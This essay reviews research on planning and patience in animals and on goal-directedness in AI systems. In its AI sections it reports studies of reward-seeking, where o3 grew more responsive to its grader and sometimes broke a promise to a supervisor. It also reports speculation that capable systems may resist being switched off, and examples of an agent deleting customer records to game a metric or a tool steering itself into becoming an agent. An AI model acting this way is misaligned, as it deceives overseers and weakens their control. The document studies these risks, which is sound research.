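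In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) showed crows a baited apparatus, let them choose from five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The right tool depended on which apparatus the crows had seen, and they chose correctly. A fixed preference for one rewarding tool cannot explain this result, but a crow could still succeed by remembering the apparatus and following a learned rule that pairs it with a tool.

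Even if the ravens do plan, they are poor examples of planning without broad ability. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) found in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* that ravens do about as well as apes on a wide range of tests. Apes and ravens therefore fit Dung's expectation that species that plan well are also good at many other things.

### A spider that chooses its route

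*Portia*, a genus of jumping spider that hunts other spiders, is a better candidate for narrow foresight. It often takes an indirect path to a spot it can attack from. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes an experiment that began with the spider on top of a tower. From there it could see two displays, one with lures made from prey spiders and the other with pieces of dead leaf, and the raised pathway to each. The platform was surrounded by water, which *Portia* avoids. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down and walk directly away from them before joining the correct pathway.

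A similar experiment put a dead spider in one box and left the other empty. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that all 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders tested chose the correct path more often than chance would predict. The spiders could not see or smell the prey after climbing down, so they must have made some use of what they had seen from the top.

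The spiders may not have remembered the whole route. As they climbed down, they seemed intent on the start of the correct path, and a spider that had picked out this starting point could walk to it and follow the path from there. This would still be planning, because the spider chooses where to go to reach prey it cannot see. But the plan might have only one or two steps and last a few minutes.

*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* says that *Portia* hunts in more varied ways than any other genus of spider. It catches prey in the open, builds webs and invades the webs of others, and one species waits until its prey is busy wrapping an insect before it moves in. All this flexibility serves hunting, however. The experiments show that a very small brain can support some planning in the domain for which it evolved, but they give no reason to think that *Portia* would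 save a tool overnight.

### General intelligence within and between species

A general factor can account for much of the variation in language models' test scores. In animals, the term can refer to differences among individuals of one species, where an individual that does well on one kind of task tends to do well on others. It can also refer to the same pattern across species, based on each species' average performance.

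If all scrub-jays had equally good memories, memory could set them apart from chickens without contributing to a general intelligence factor among scrub-jays. Finding such a factor in a species also doesn't show that the species is clever. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, found evidence of one among cotton-top tamarins, small monkeys that are not usually considered as intelligent as apes.

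Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the evidence and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but said researchers still had to show that the statistical factor measures intelligence. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes a common standard, under which every test loads positively on one factor that explains more than 30% of the variation.

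Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, reply that a general intelligence factor is a statistical summary, not a trait that evolution could act on. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a related point in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Test scores can rise and fall together because all the tests draw on one ability, or because each test draws on several separate abilities, some of which other tests also use.

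In animals, temperament is another possible cause. Kabadayi and Osvath had to exclude one raven from the tool task because he was too afraid of the apparatus. A bird like that would do badly in any test with unfamiliar equipment, and a few such birds could produce a general factor that reflected boldness more than intelligence.

Comparing species is also difficult because a test may suit one species' body or habits better than another's. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015) discusses a study of 567 animals from 36 species, in which animals had to reach around a transparent cylinder for food rather than directly at it, and to stop searching where food had previously been. Species with larger brains did better, but the tasks did not test planning. Beran objects that they measure whether an animal can hold back a movement, which is only one part of what people mean by self-control.

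### Patience in monkeys, apes, jays and cuttlefish

Researchers have tested more species for patience than for planning, because the patience test is simpler. An animal chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later. Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser (2005), in *The ecology and evolution of patience in two New World monkeys*, offered common marmosets and cotton-top tamarins two food pellets immediately or six after a delay. They lengthened the delay by a second after each session in which a monkey preferred the six pellets and shortened it by a second after each session in which it preferred the two, until it chose both equally often.

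The five marmosets reached that point at 14.4 seconds on average and the six tamarins at 7.9. Even the least patient marmoset, at 10.0 seconds, waited longer than the most patient tamarin, at 9.8. The two species have similar social lives and almost the same ratio of brain to body weight, but different diets. Marmosets spend about 70% of their feeding time on tree gum, which they get by gouging the bark and waiting for it to flow. Tamarins eat more insects, which a monkey has to grab before they escape.

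Stevens and colleagues also compared the monkeys with a forager that maximises food per second. A marmoset needed about 8.4 seconds to get and eat two pellets, so such a forager would wait for six only if getting and eating them took less than about 25 seconds. Eating six took 18.5 seconds, leaving between six and seven seconds for waiting. The marmosets waited twice that long, whereas the tamarins waited about as long as a rate-maximising forager would. This suggests that evolution made marmosets more patient rather than making tamarins less patient.

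The monkeys had grown up in captivity without foraging for gum or insects, so the difference is probably inherited. Diet is still a tentative explanation, since any two species differ in many ways, but *Will Travel for Food* (Stevens, Rosati and colleagues, 2005) gave it some support. When the larger reward was further away instead of later, tamarins, which range more widely in the wild, went further for it than marmosets did. Marmosets' greater patience therefore does not extend to travelling, let alone to every kind of problem.

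Tool use may matter as well as diet. Paglieri and Addessi (2011), in *Why Capuchins Monkeys (Cebus apella) Have the Patience of a Saint?*, found that capuchins waited for the larger reward more often than marmosets or tamarins, and about as often as bonobos and chimpanzees. They suggest that the capuchins' ability to use tools might explain this.

Within a species, more patient individuals often score better on cognitive tests. Beran and Hopkins (2018), in *Self-Control in Chimpanzees Relates to General Intelligence*, gave 40 chimpanzees a test of patience and a set of cognitive tests that did not involve self-control. The chimpanzees with higher general scores were better at waiting. Their scores were more closely linked to how well they waited once they had decided to than to how often they chose the delayed reward.

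*Waiting for a better possibility* (Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton, 2022) found an even closer link in ten Eurasian jays. The birds took five tests of memory, spatial understanding and learning. They could then eat bread or cheese at once, or wait for a mealworm that they could see in a closed drawer. The longest wait was 320 seconds. When the immediate food was the bird's second favourite, the rank correlation between patience and test scores was 0.96, meaning that in 44 of the 45 possible pairs of birds, the more patient one also ranked higher on the tests.

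This result should be treated with caution because it comes from only ten jays, and one component explained 93.4% of the variation in their test scores, far more than is typical in people. Differences in hunger, confidence or experience with experiments could explain why some jays both scored higher on all five tests and waited longer, though the jays did stop waiting quickly when the mealworm was out of reach.

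The same pattern may hold beyond birds and mammals. Schnell and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which cuttlefish that waited longer did better at reversal learning, where an animal has to change its choice after the experimenter switches which option brings food. *Fairly flexible* (2025) reports a different result in five squirrel monkeys that had to pull out rods to get food. The monkey with the best self-control did worst at this task, and the only one to master it ranked between third and fifth in tests of self-control. With only five monkeys, that could easily be chance.

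### Waiting is not the same as planning

A jay that waits for a mealworm can see the mealworm the whole time. It has to resist the bread, but it does not have to imagine a future situation and work out what to do about it, as a raven may have to when it saves a token for an absent trader. Lind adds that waiting can be an ordinary learned behaviour. A young predator catches more prey by stalking quietly than by rushing in, so the reward strengthens the habit of holding still.

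Planning often requires some patience, as when the ravens had to leave food on the tray to take the stone. But an animal can wait without planning, so the results from chimpanzees, jays and cuttlefish support a link between intelligence and patience, and only indirectly support a link between intelligence and foresight. A direct test would be to give the same animals a tool-saving task and a broad set of cognitive tests, and see whether the best planners also scored highest on the cognitive tests.

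Even if patience and general test scores rise together among individuals of the same species, the pattern between species could be different. Suppose three marmosets wait 10, 11 and 12 seconds and score 5, 6 and 7 on a general test, while three monkeys of another species wait 1, 2 and 3 seconds and score 8, 9 and 10. Patience and test scores are perfectly correlated within each species, but the correlation across all six animals is −0.78 because the more patient species has the lower scores.

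Something like this could happen if differences between individuals have different causes from differences between species. Good health, a calm temperament or a more efficient brain may make one jay better than another at both waiting and solving problems. Over many generations, however, natural selection can extend how far ahead a species looks in one domain while leaving its general intelligence much the same. For example, a diet of gum can favour patience with food, and hunting dangerous spiders can favour planning a route.

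## Does succeeding at long tasks require stronger goals?

Little is likely to go wrong while a marmoset waits for gum, but an AI system that works alone for a week will run into missing files, mistaken assumptions and tools that stop working, and it has to return to its task after each setback. Goal-directedness might therefore have to rise with the length of the tasks a system can finish, even though Dung treats goal-directedness and planning as conceptually independent.

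### Soares's argument

Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that nobody can write out a complete plan for a big engineering project, because the world is so large and unpredictable that the plan would need a branch for every possible surprise. A system that succeeds must therefore notice when something has gone wrong, understand it and find another way to the same result. If it pursued a different result after each setback, it would rarely achieve the original one.

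Soares calls this habit of returning to a target "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, which describes what a system does and implies nothing about feelings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. Soares concludes that success at long tasks and wanting are more or less the same fact, and that finding the first without the second would at least be extremely surprising.

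Two further claims make the conclusion alarming. The first is that the system's target may differ from the one developers trained it to pursue. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good food and the admiration of friends, and eventually invented birth control. The second claim is that a system skilled at getting around obstacles may also try to get around attempts to switch it off.

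The claim that long tasks require recovery from surprises is hard to dispute for open-ended work, though one commenter doubted that it covers design work, where designers have fewer events to respond to. The claim about switching off needs more support. A satnav reliably returns to its target by working out a new route after every wrong turn, yet MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that navigation systems show no drive to preserve themselves. A satnav's software represents roads and traffic but cannot represent its own off switch, whereas an agent that manages a company's servers might well represent its own.

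### Whose goal it is

In the discussion under Soares's post, several critics accepted that a successful system as a whole has to keep returning to its target, but they doubted that the model inside it needs a goal of its own.

The goal could be in the prompt or the scaffold rather than in the model. At every step, the scaffold can prompt the model for the action that would best achieve X, given everything that has happened so far. The system then pursues X for months, while the model only answers a series of questions and would answer equally well about Y. One critic compared this to an employee with no interest in the long run whose manager keeps redirecting the work. Whoever writes the prompt controls what the system pursues, and many arguments about AI risk assume that people cannot have this control. Defenders of Soares replied that such a system would be much safer but would still want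 things by Soares's definition.

The goal could also last only as long as the task. Someone may concentrate hard on a crossword for an hour and then forget about it, and an assistant could likewise overcome every obstacle in one request and then move on to the next. According to a later review of Soares's post, a system might also have a long-term goal but a stronger preference for acting honestly and helpfully, which would prevail when the two conflicted.

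Or the model could be imitating people. Language models learn from human text, in which engineers often try again after a failed test, so the model may persist because that is how such text usually continues.

These accounts lead to different predictions.

| Account | As systems finish longer tasks | When the instructions change |
|---|---|---|
| The model has goals of its own | Its behaviour serves some target more consistently, perhaps not the one it was given | The same target shows up in unrelated tasks |
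| The goal is in the prompt or scaffold | The whole system persists more, but the model alone need not | The system switches to the new target |
| The goal lasts for one task | The model persists more within each task | The model drops the old target |
| The persistence is imitated | Persistence is weakest where human examples are rare | Persistence depends on the kind of person the prompt brings to mind |

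One critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that judges, not knowing which was which, would prefer at least half the time to novels picked at random from an American bookshop. If that happened, the critic thought there was an 85% chance that a system as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it, but didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept. Another participant replied that a precise definition would require many more scientific insights. Researchers have since measured parts of what the two sides disagreed about.

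### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal stated in the prompt. Their formula is

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*₁ − *R*₀)

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*₁ is the best average result that the model's abilities would allow. To estimate *R*₁, they tested each skill separately and simulated a model that used all of them fully.

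In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, choosing from up to five, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17 centimetres but reaches only 16.5. It has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over the random average, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A less able model that can reach at most 16 centimetres, and does, scores 1 despite its shorter tower.

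Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. The amount of text the models had to keep track of did not explain the drop.

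Another task more closely resembles the obstacles Soares describes. The model had to plan and build two towers of similar height while the software replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to using their full abilities, though neither did the task perfectly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given pair of towers but did no better than the other models on the larger task. Across all the tasks, Everitt and colleagues found that a model's capability had little to do with its goal-directedness.

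The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model and that persistence doesn't come entirely from the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could do.

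This study can't refute Soares, partly because the two definitions treat ability in opposite ways. Soares counts skill at getting around obstacles as part of wanting, so wanting rises with success at long tasks almost by definition, as Soares admits. Everitt and colleagues divide ability out, so a model can score 1 and still be unable to complete long tasks. A low score may also reflect a competing goal, since developers often train models to be brief. The study also left out reasoning models, which kept making up the results of their own actions, and the models it included could finish only much shorter tasks than today's models can.

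Some evidence supports Soares's premise that long tasks call for persistence and adaptability. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of such traits. SWE-bench scores had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on its adaptability test, which is based on developmental psychology, and correlations above 0.8 with scores on three other tests. But models that are better overall would tend to do better on both kinds of test. A model can also adapt well while pursuing any target, including one that changes with every prompt.

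### Consistent errors and random errors

If capable models increasingly pursue targets of their own, their mistakes should become more consistent, because each mistake would serve the same wrong target. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same question many times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

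Suppose the right answer is 10 and each of three models answers four times.

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 14, 12, 14 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| B | 8, 14, 8, 14 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| C | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A and B miss by the same amounts, but A always misses in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues used a version of this split based on probabilities for multiple-choice questions. For programming, they recorded which tests the model's code passed. They took at least 30 samples for most questions.

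The clearest result is that models' errors were more incoherent on questions that they reasoned about for longer. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, and coding agents' errors were also more incoherent on tasks that took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer ones were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. However, giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the model had more chance to catch its own errors.

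Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly more random on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

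Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. MacDermott and colleagues define coherence as how similar a system's goal is from one decision to the next, and they note that more intelligence doesn't necessarily make a system more coherent.

The evidence against Soares is weaker than the word "incoherent" suggests. Model C in the table has an error-incoherence of 100%, yet it comes closest to the target every time. As a system gets better at reaching its target, its few remaining errors may be mostly random, so high incoherence is compatible with very strong goal-directedness. The measure also compares separate attempts, so a model that persistently pursued one wrong target in one attempt and a different wrong target in the next would look incoherent, but each attempt could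 still do harm.

The tasks also had correct answers, and the models had learned to aim for them. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve.

### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, the rewards come from a grader, which may be another AI model or a program that runs tests. A model could learn to do what its user wants or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two behaviors look the same whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

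Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote fake articles and textbooks about how a grader scores computer code. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to write a repeated operation, while OpenAI's leaders prefer ordinary loops. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies write the feature:

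grader gap = rate when the grader likes it − rate when the grader dislikes it

If the first copy used list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 35%, the gap would be 45 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its developers would have a negative gap. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might assume its users like them too.

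Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to rise from early versions to late ones, whether the grader was set against the user, the developer or an invented European regulation. When the grader wasn't involved, the gaps stayed small, so the models had become more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general.

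The effect extended to honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. The late version's willingness to keep the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing at any cost. This belief hardly affected the early version. In another case, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, and it answered 4 when a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers.

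The method passed two checks on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. In the first, they trained models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders, and the method used short programming tasks to correctly identify whom each model favoured. The second used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks. This version had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

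This result is a problem for the view that all of a model's goals come from its prompt, because nobody instructed o3 to please a grader, and the tendency appeared in tasks as different as coding style and keeping promises. It fits Soares's prediction that models will acquire targets other than those people intend. It gives less support to the claim that long tasks are the cause, because later versions had more training of every kind, and Højmark and colleagues did not vary task length.

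The finding may also not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 and o3 come from different developers and were trained differently, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the Olmo 3 result means that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a growing grader gap.

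Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* falls between Soares's view and that of Hägele and colleagues. It describes current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like the pursuit of good scores in training and tests.

### Why varied training could strengthen one goal

One critic in the 2023 discussion agreed that more powerful systems would probably come to want things, including reward, but thought Soares exaggerated the role of long tasks. Another participant asked whether the critic thought general competence was the real cause. Recent theory gives a reason why breadth of training might matter.

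Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, a post about a simplified model of reinforcement learning, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts, and a habit becomes 1% stronger with each attempt in which it helps. A local habit, such as a trick for one accounting program, helps in only one environment. The habit of working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, but it starts out only a thousandth as strong as each local habit.

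If all 1,000 attempts take place in one environment, reward-seeking and the local habit both grow about 21,000-fold, so reward-seeking remains a thousandth as strong as the local habit. If the attempts are spread over 100 environments, each local habit grows by about 10% over its ten attempts. Reward-seeking grows over all 1,000 and ends up about 19 times as strong as any local habit.

The simplified model in *Physics of RL* has a similar pattern. Training had to be more varied for reward-seeking to dominate when reward-seeking was rarer at the start. The required variety plotted against the starting rate was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate required variety to increase by a roughly constant factor.

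This mechanism would give generality and goal-directedness a common cause. A company that wants a general assistant has a reason to train it on many kinds of work. This variety would weaken habits that suit only one kind of work and strengthen any aim that helps in all of them. The model would become more general, and its behaviour would serve a single objective more consistently across tasks. Training software only to drive would have much less of this effect.

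However, reward-seeking is only one of the strategies that work everywhere. Arithmetic, careful reading and checking one's work also help in many environments, and these are skills rather than goals. An honest effort to do what the user asked would spread just as well wherever the grader is accurate. Reward-seeking has an advantage mainly where the grader makes exploitable mistakes, so by fixing the graders, a developer might be able to increase the variety of environments without strengthening reward-seeking. Comparing o3 with Olmo 3 can't settle this. Researchers would have to train copies of one model with equal computing power but different numbers of environments, then measure each copy's grader gap.

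An AI system can have a strong drive for reward without making long plans. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode, meaning the attempt being graded. Such a model might go to great lengths to pass a test, with no regard for what happens afterward. It would be highly goal-directed, but its planning horizon would end with the episode.

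### Starting a goal without being asked

A system that works on a request for a week is pursuing a goal that someone gave it. Starting a project without being asked would be a different behavior, and most tests of long tasks cannot detect it because they begin with an instruction.

Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, tries to measure this kind of initiative. The scale gives a system two scores from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, including memory over time and goal formation. The active score covers work that a user has started, and the ambient score covers periods when no user is engaged. To get an ambient score of 4 or more, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test by doing something that arises from its own internal state, without any prompt, schedule or outside event. A program that posts a quotation every hour would fail, but one that wakes every hour and acts according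 to its memories and current state could pass, because the clock determines only when it runs.

| System | Active average | Ambient average |
|---|---|---|
| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Presgraves attributes everything that Claude Code, Manus and Hermes Agent do in idle periods to schedules. Only Airi, a companion system, passed the Idle-Gap Test. Presgraves developed Airi, was the only rater, and scored the other five systems mostly from public documents, so Airi's lead needs independent confirmation.

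Presgraves also calls self-started behaviour and METR's task time horizon "orthogonal by construction". They are independent by definition, since METR assigns every task in its tests and Presgraves looks at what a system does when nobody has assigned one, but they could still rise together in practice. The scale's two averages are also defined separately, yet they correlate at 0.89 across these six systems. Without Airi the correlation is 0.45, though five systems are too few for that to mean much.

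A designer could plausibly separate starting work without a request from finishing long tasks. A developer can put a weak model in a loop that wakes it every hour and lets it choose what to do, and it will start projects that it cannot finish. A much stronger model in an ordinary chat product stops when it has answered. Starting without a request therefore depends heavily on the software around the model, whereas finishing a long task also requires a capable model.

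The boundary is less clear inside a long task. An agent that has a week to improve a company's website may decide by itself to rewrite the payment system. The user set the overall goal, but the agent chose this part of the work, and longer tasks require more such choices. Reward-seeking is also hard to classify. The user did not ask for it, so it is not a given goal, but a model that seeks reward only in the current episode would have no reason to act without a task. It could score 0 on every ambient measure and still pursue the wrong goal whenever it had a task.

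## Does learning to act make a system more intelligent?

A designer who worries that a system will pursue the wrong goal could build a tool AI, which gives people information or plans and leaves the action to them. But if systems learn best by acting, limiting their autonomy will also limit their capability.

### Showing a plan or carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky (2012) made an early case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky was helping to run GiveWell, which recommends charities, and explained why it would not recommend the institute, a nonprofit that wanted the first superhuman AI to have goals compatible with human values. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such an AI above 90%, even if a hundred experts had checked its goals, and thought that the institute had neglected tool AI, which he considered safer.

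Karnofsky compares two programs, a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a set of data *D*. The tool then shows its user *A*, along with the likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries *A* out. Google Maps works like the tool, because it scores several routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to choose. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can use the same calculation in either program, and the plan will be equally good in both. Autonomy would then be causally independent of capability and of planning horizon. Karnofsky found it intuitive, though without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any of them.

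Some critics objected that a program must collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool treats its data, *D*, as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can explain what to collect and why, and people can decide whether to collect it. Once some kinds of request had proved safe, people could let the tool carry them out without approval. This reasonably answers the worry about safety, but it leaves open how much worse a system becomes when it cannot choose its own data.

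### What a system gains by choosing

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that the loss is large. (The essay misdates Karnofsky's, which Karnofsky posted on 11 May 2012, to 2013.) Part of the argument is economic: customers want the job done, not advice about it. The more surprising part is that agency improves a system even at classification and prediction, the work for which people would build a tool. Gwern describes useful choices at several levels:

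- within one computation, which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to continue, and when to consult a memory or a database;
- during training, which examples to study and how much to adjust after each error;
- in gathering data, which new examples to ask for;
- in design, how to arrange the network itself;
- in an environment, which experiments to run or moves to try.

When a network translates a sentence, attention lets it give more weight to the words that matter for the next word of the translation. A network can also save computation by deciding when to stop. Suppose it is given 90 easy questions that need one step each and 10 hard ones that need ten. If it always runs for ten steps, it uses 1,000 steps in total. If it stops as soon as it has a good answer, it uses 190. Developers have to penalize the network for each step during training, or it will learn to run for as many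 steps as it can.

Choosing data can save even more. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 samples of glue, each baked at a slightly higher temperature than the one before, and wants to find the temperature at which the glue starts to fail. If sample 500 holds, the threshold must be higher, so the next test is on sample 750. Each test halves the possibilities. The threshold could be in any of 1,001 places, including the cases where all the samples hold or all fail, and ten tests always find it because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

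Testing ten samples at random would leave about 166 possible places for the threshold on average. Narrowing it to ten places would take about 180 random tests. An even chance of finding the exact place would take about 700, because the samples on both sides of the threshold must be tested. In general, the number of tests needed to reduce the error to *ε* is proportional to 1/*ε* for random tests but only to log(1/*ε*) for chosen ones, so halving the error doubles the number of random tests but adds only one chosen test. Gwern cites this result from work on active learning, in which a system picks the examples that people should label.

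This example is close to a best case because the manufacturer already knows the order of the samples and every test is reliable. If one test in ten gave the wrong answer, an early mistake could send the search into the wrong half, so the manufacturer would have to repeat tests. The procedure also needs very little autonomy. A program could name the next sample and a technician could decide whether to test it, as Karnofsky suggests. The technician would have to approve only ten tests, and this would not reduce the saving, which comes from using each result to choose the next test.

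AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which took it to roughly professional level. It then played against itself and became superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that never occur in human games. Human games leave out many positions because experts avoid terrible moves. For example, few good players would copy their opponent's every move on the opposite side of the board, so a program trained only on their games may respond badly to someone who does.

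Random exploration would not fill these gaps. Suppose a robot arm must make 20 correct movements in a row to grip a cup, with four options for each movement. A random sequence would succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, so a data set of random sequences would probably contain no successes to learn from. If the robot could tell after each movement whether it was getting closer and build on what worked, it would need at most 80 trials.

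There is direct evidence that better data makes better language models, though people chose much of that data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's best public data and best public training recipe from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Researchers improved the data by collecting more of the web and filtering it, in some cases with a classifier trained to predict which text would help. The gain from better data may be smaller for the largest models, which have more room for mediocre text. The study supports Gwern's claim that the choice of data matters a great deal, but gives much less support to the claim that the system itself has to choose it.

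### An agent can always refrain from acting

Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent is at least as good as a tool. Any agent can turn itself into a tool by doing nothing except communicate, so it can match the tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. If *T* is the set of strategies open to a tool, *A* is the larger set open to an agent, and *V*(*s*) is how well strategy *s* performs, then

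max {*V*(*s*) : *s* in *A*} ≥ max {*V*(*s*) : *s* in *T*}

This holds for any set and any subset of it. But it compares the best strategies available, and a real system has to find its strategy. Gwern therefore assumes that the agent has enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, and enough time left to benefit from its experiments.

These assumptions can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose a tool's advice is worth 10 points a day. An agent can give the same advice or try any of five actions, one of which is worth 12 points a day and the other four nothing. If it tries each action once, it earns 12 points in five days, while the advice would have earned 50. After that it earns 2 points a day more than the tool, so it needs another 19 days to make up the 38-point difference, and the tool does better on a three-week project.

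The proof also leaves out the cost of training. With a fixed budget, a developer who pays for a model to practise acting has less to spend on teaching it to predict, so the agent may start with a worse understanding of the world. *V* also includes only what the developer decides to measure. If *V* measures only speed, an agent can get a better score by deleting old customer records to speed up a company's website, a strategy that no tool could use.

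Even when the assumptions hold, the inequality allows a tie. Gwern concedes that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent, so the claim that acting helps depends on the examples.

### Actions inside a computation and actions in the world

Gwern makes tools look more like agents than they are by calling all these choices actions. Attention is arithmetic on the input. A chat model without tools uses attention for every word it writes, but it cannot send an email. A system can therefore have a great deal of agency in Gwern's sense and very little autonomy. Much of the evidence for the intelligence argument comes from such systems.

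Some internal choices do lead to actions outside the system. A model may learn to recognise when it lacks a fact it needs. Looking the fact up in a private database affects nobody else, but looking it up on the web means sending a request to someone else's computer. A model that can fill in a search box can usually fill in an order form as well, because the two tasks use much the same skill. Whether it only searches or also places orders therefore depends on the permissions that the developer sets.

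A system can also act on the world through its users. Gwern points out that Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that its recommendations change the traffic. Google also collects data on where people drive and, Gwern assumes, constantly tests changes to see which ones increase use. The program therefore gets feedback on the effects of its advice.

YouTube is a clearer case because its engineers changed the training deliberately. They replaced a recommender that predicted a viewer's next video with one that used reinforcement learning to account for later effects. In a 2019 talk quoted by Gwern, the engineer who led the work called this YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years and said it could lead users "toward a different state". The viewer still decides whether to click, so the product is no more autonomous in the usual sense, but its planning horizon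 is longer. Karnofsky's distinction between showing a plan and executing it doesn't help much here, because showing the recommendation itself changes the viewer's behaviour.

A system that learns by acting doesn't have to be sold as an agent. AlphaGo became superhuman by playing Go, but it practised entirely in simulation, and a person placed its stones on the board in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. A player could choose to use such a program just to analyse finished games. Likewise, a developer can train a model to complete tasks on an isolated computer and then release it as an adviser.

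Some effects of that training would remain in the adviser. OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to what a grader rewards as its reinforcement learning went on, and this tendency is in the model itself, whether a company deploys the model in a chat window or gives it a browser. Learning to act may therefore change a model's goal-directedness in a way that a developer cannot undo by removing the tools.

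### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong describes another route from planning to acting. He imagines a tool that must find the best plan for achieving a goal with its owner's money, energy and influence. The tool is also one of the owner's resources, and may be the most effective one. For almost any goal, the best plan might then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

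This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might be a complicated scheme that happens to copy the tool's software into an agent, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

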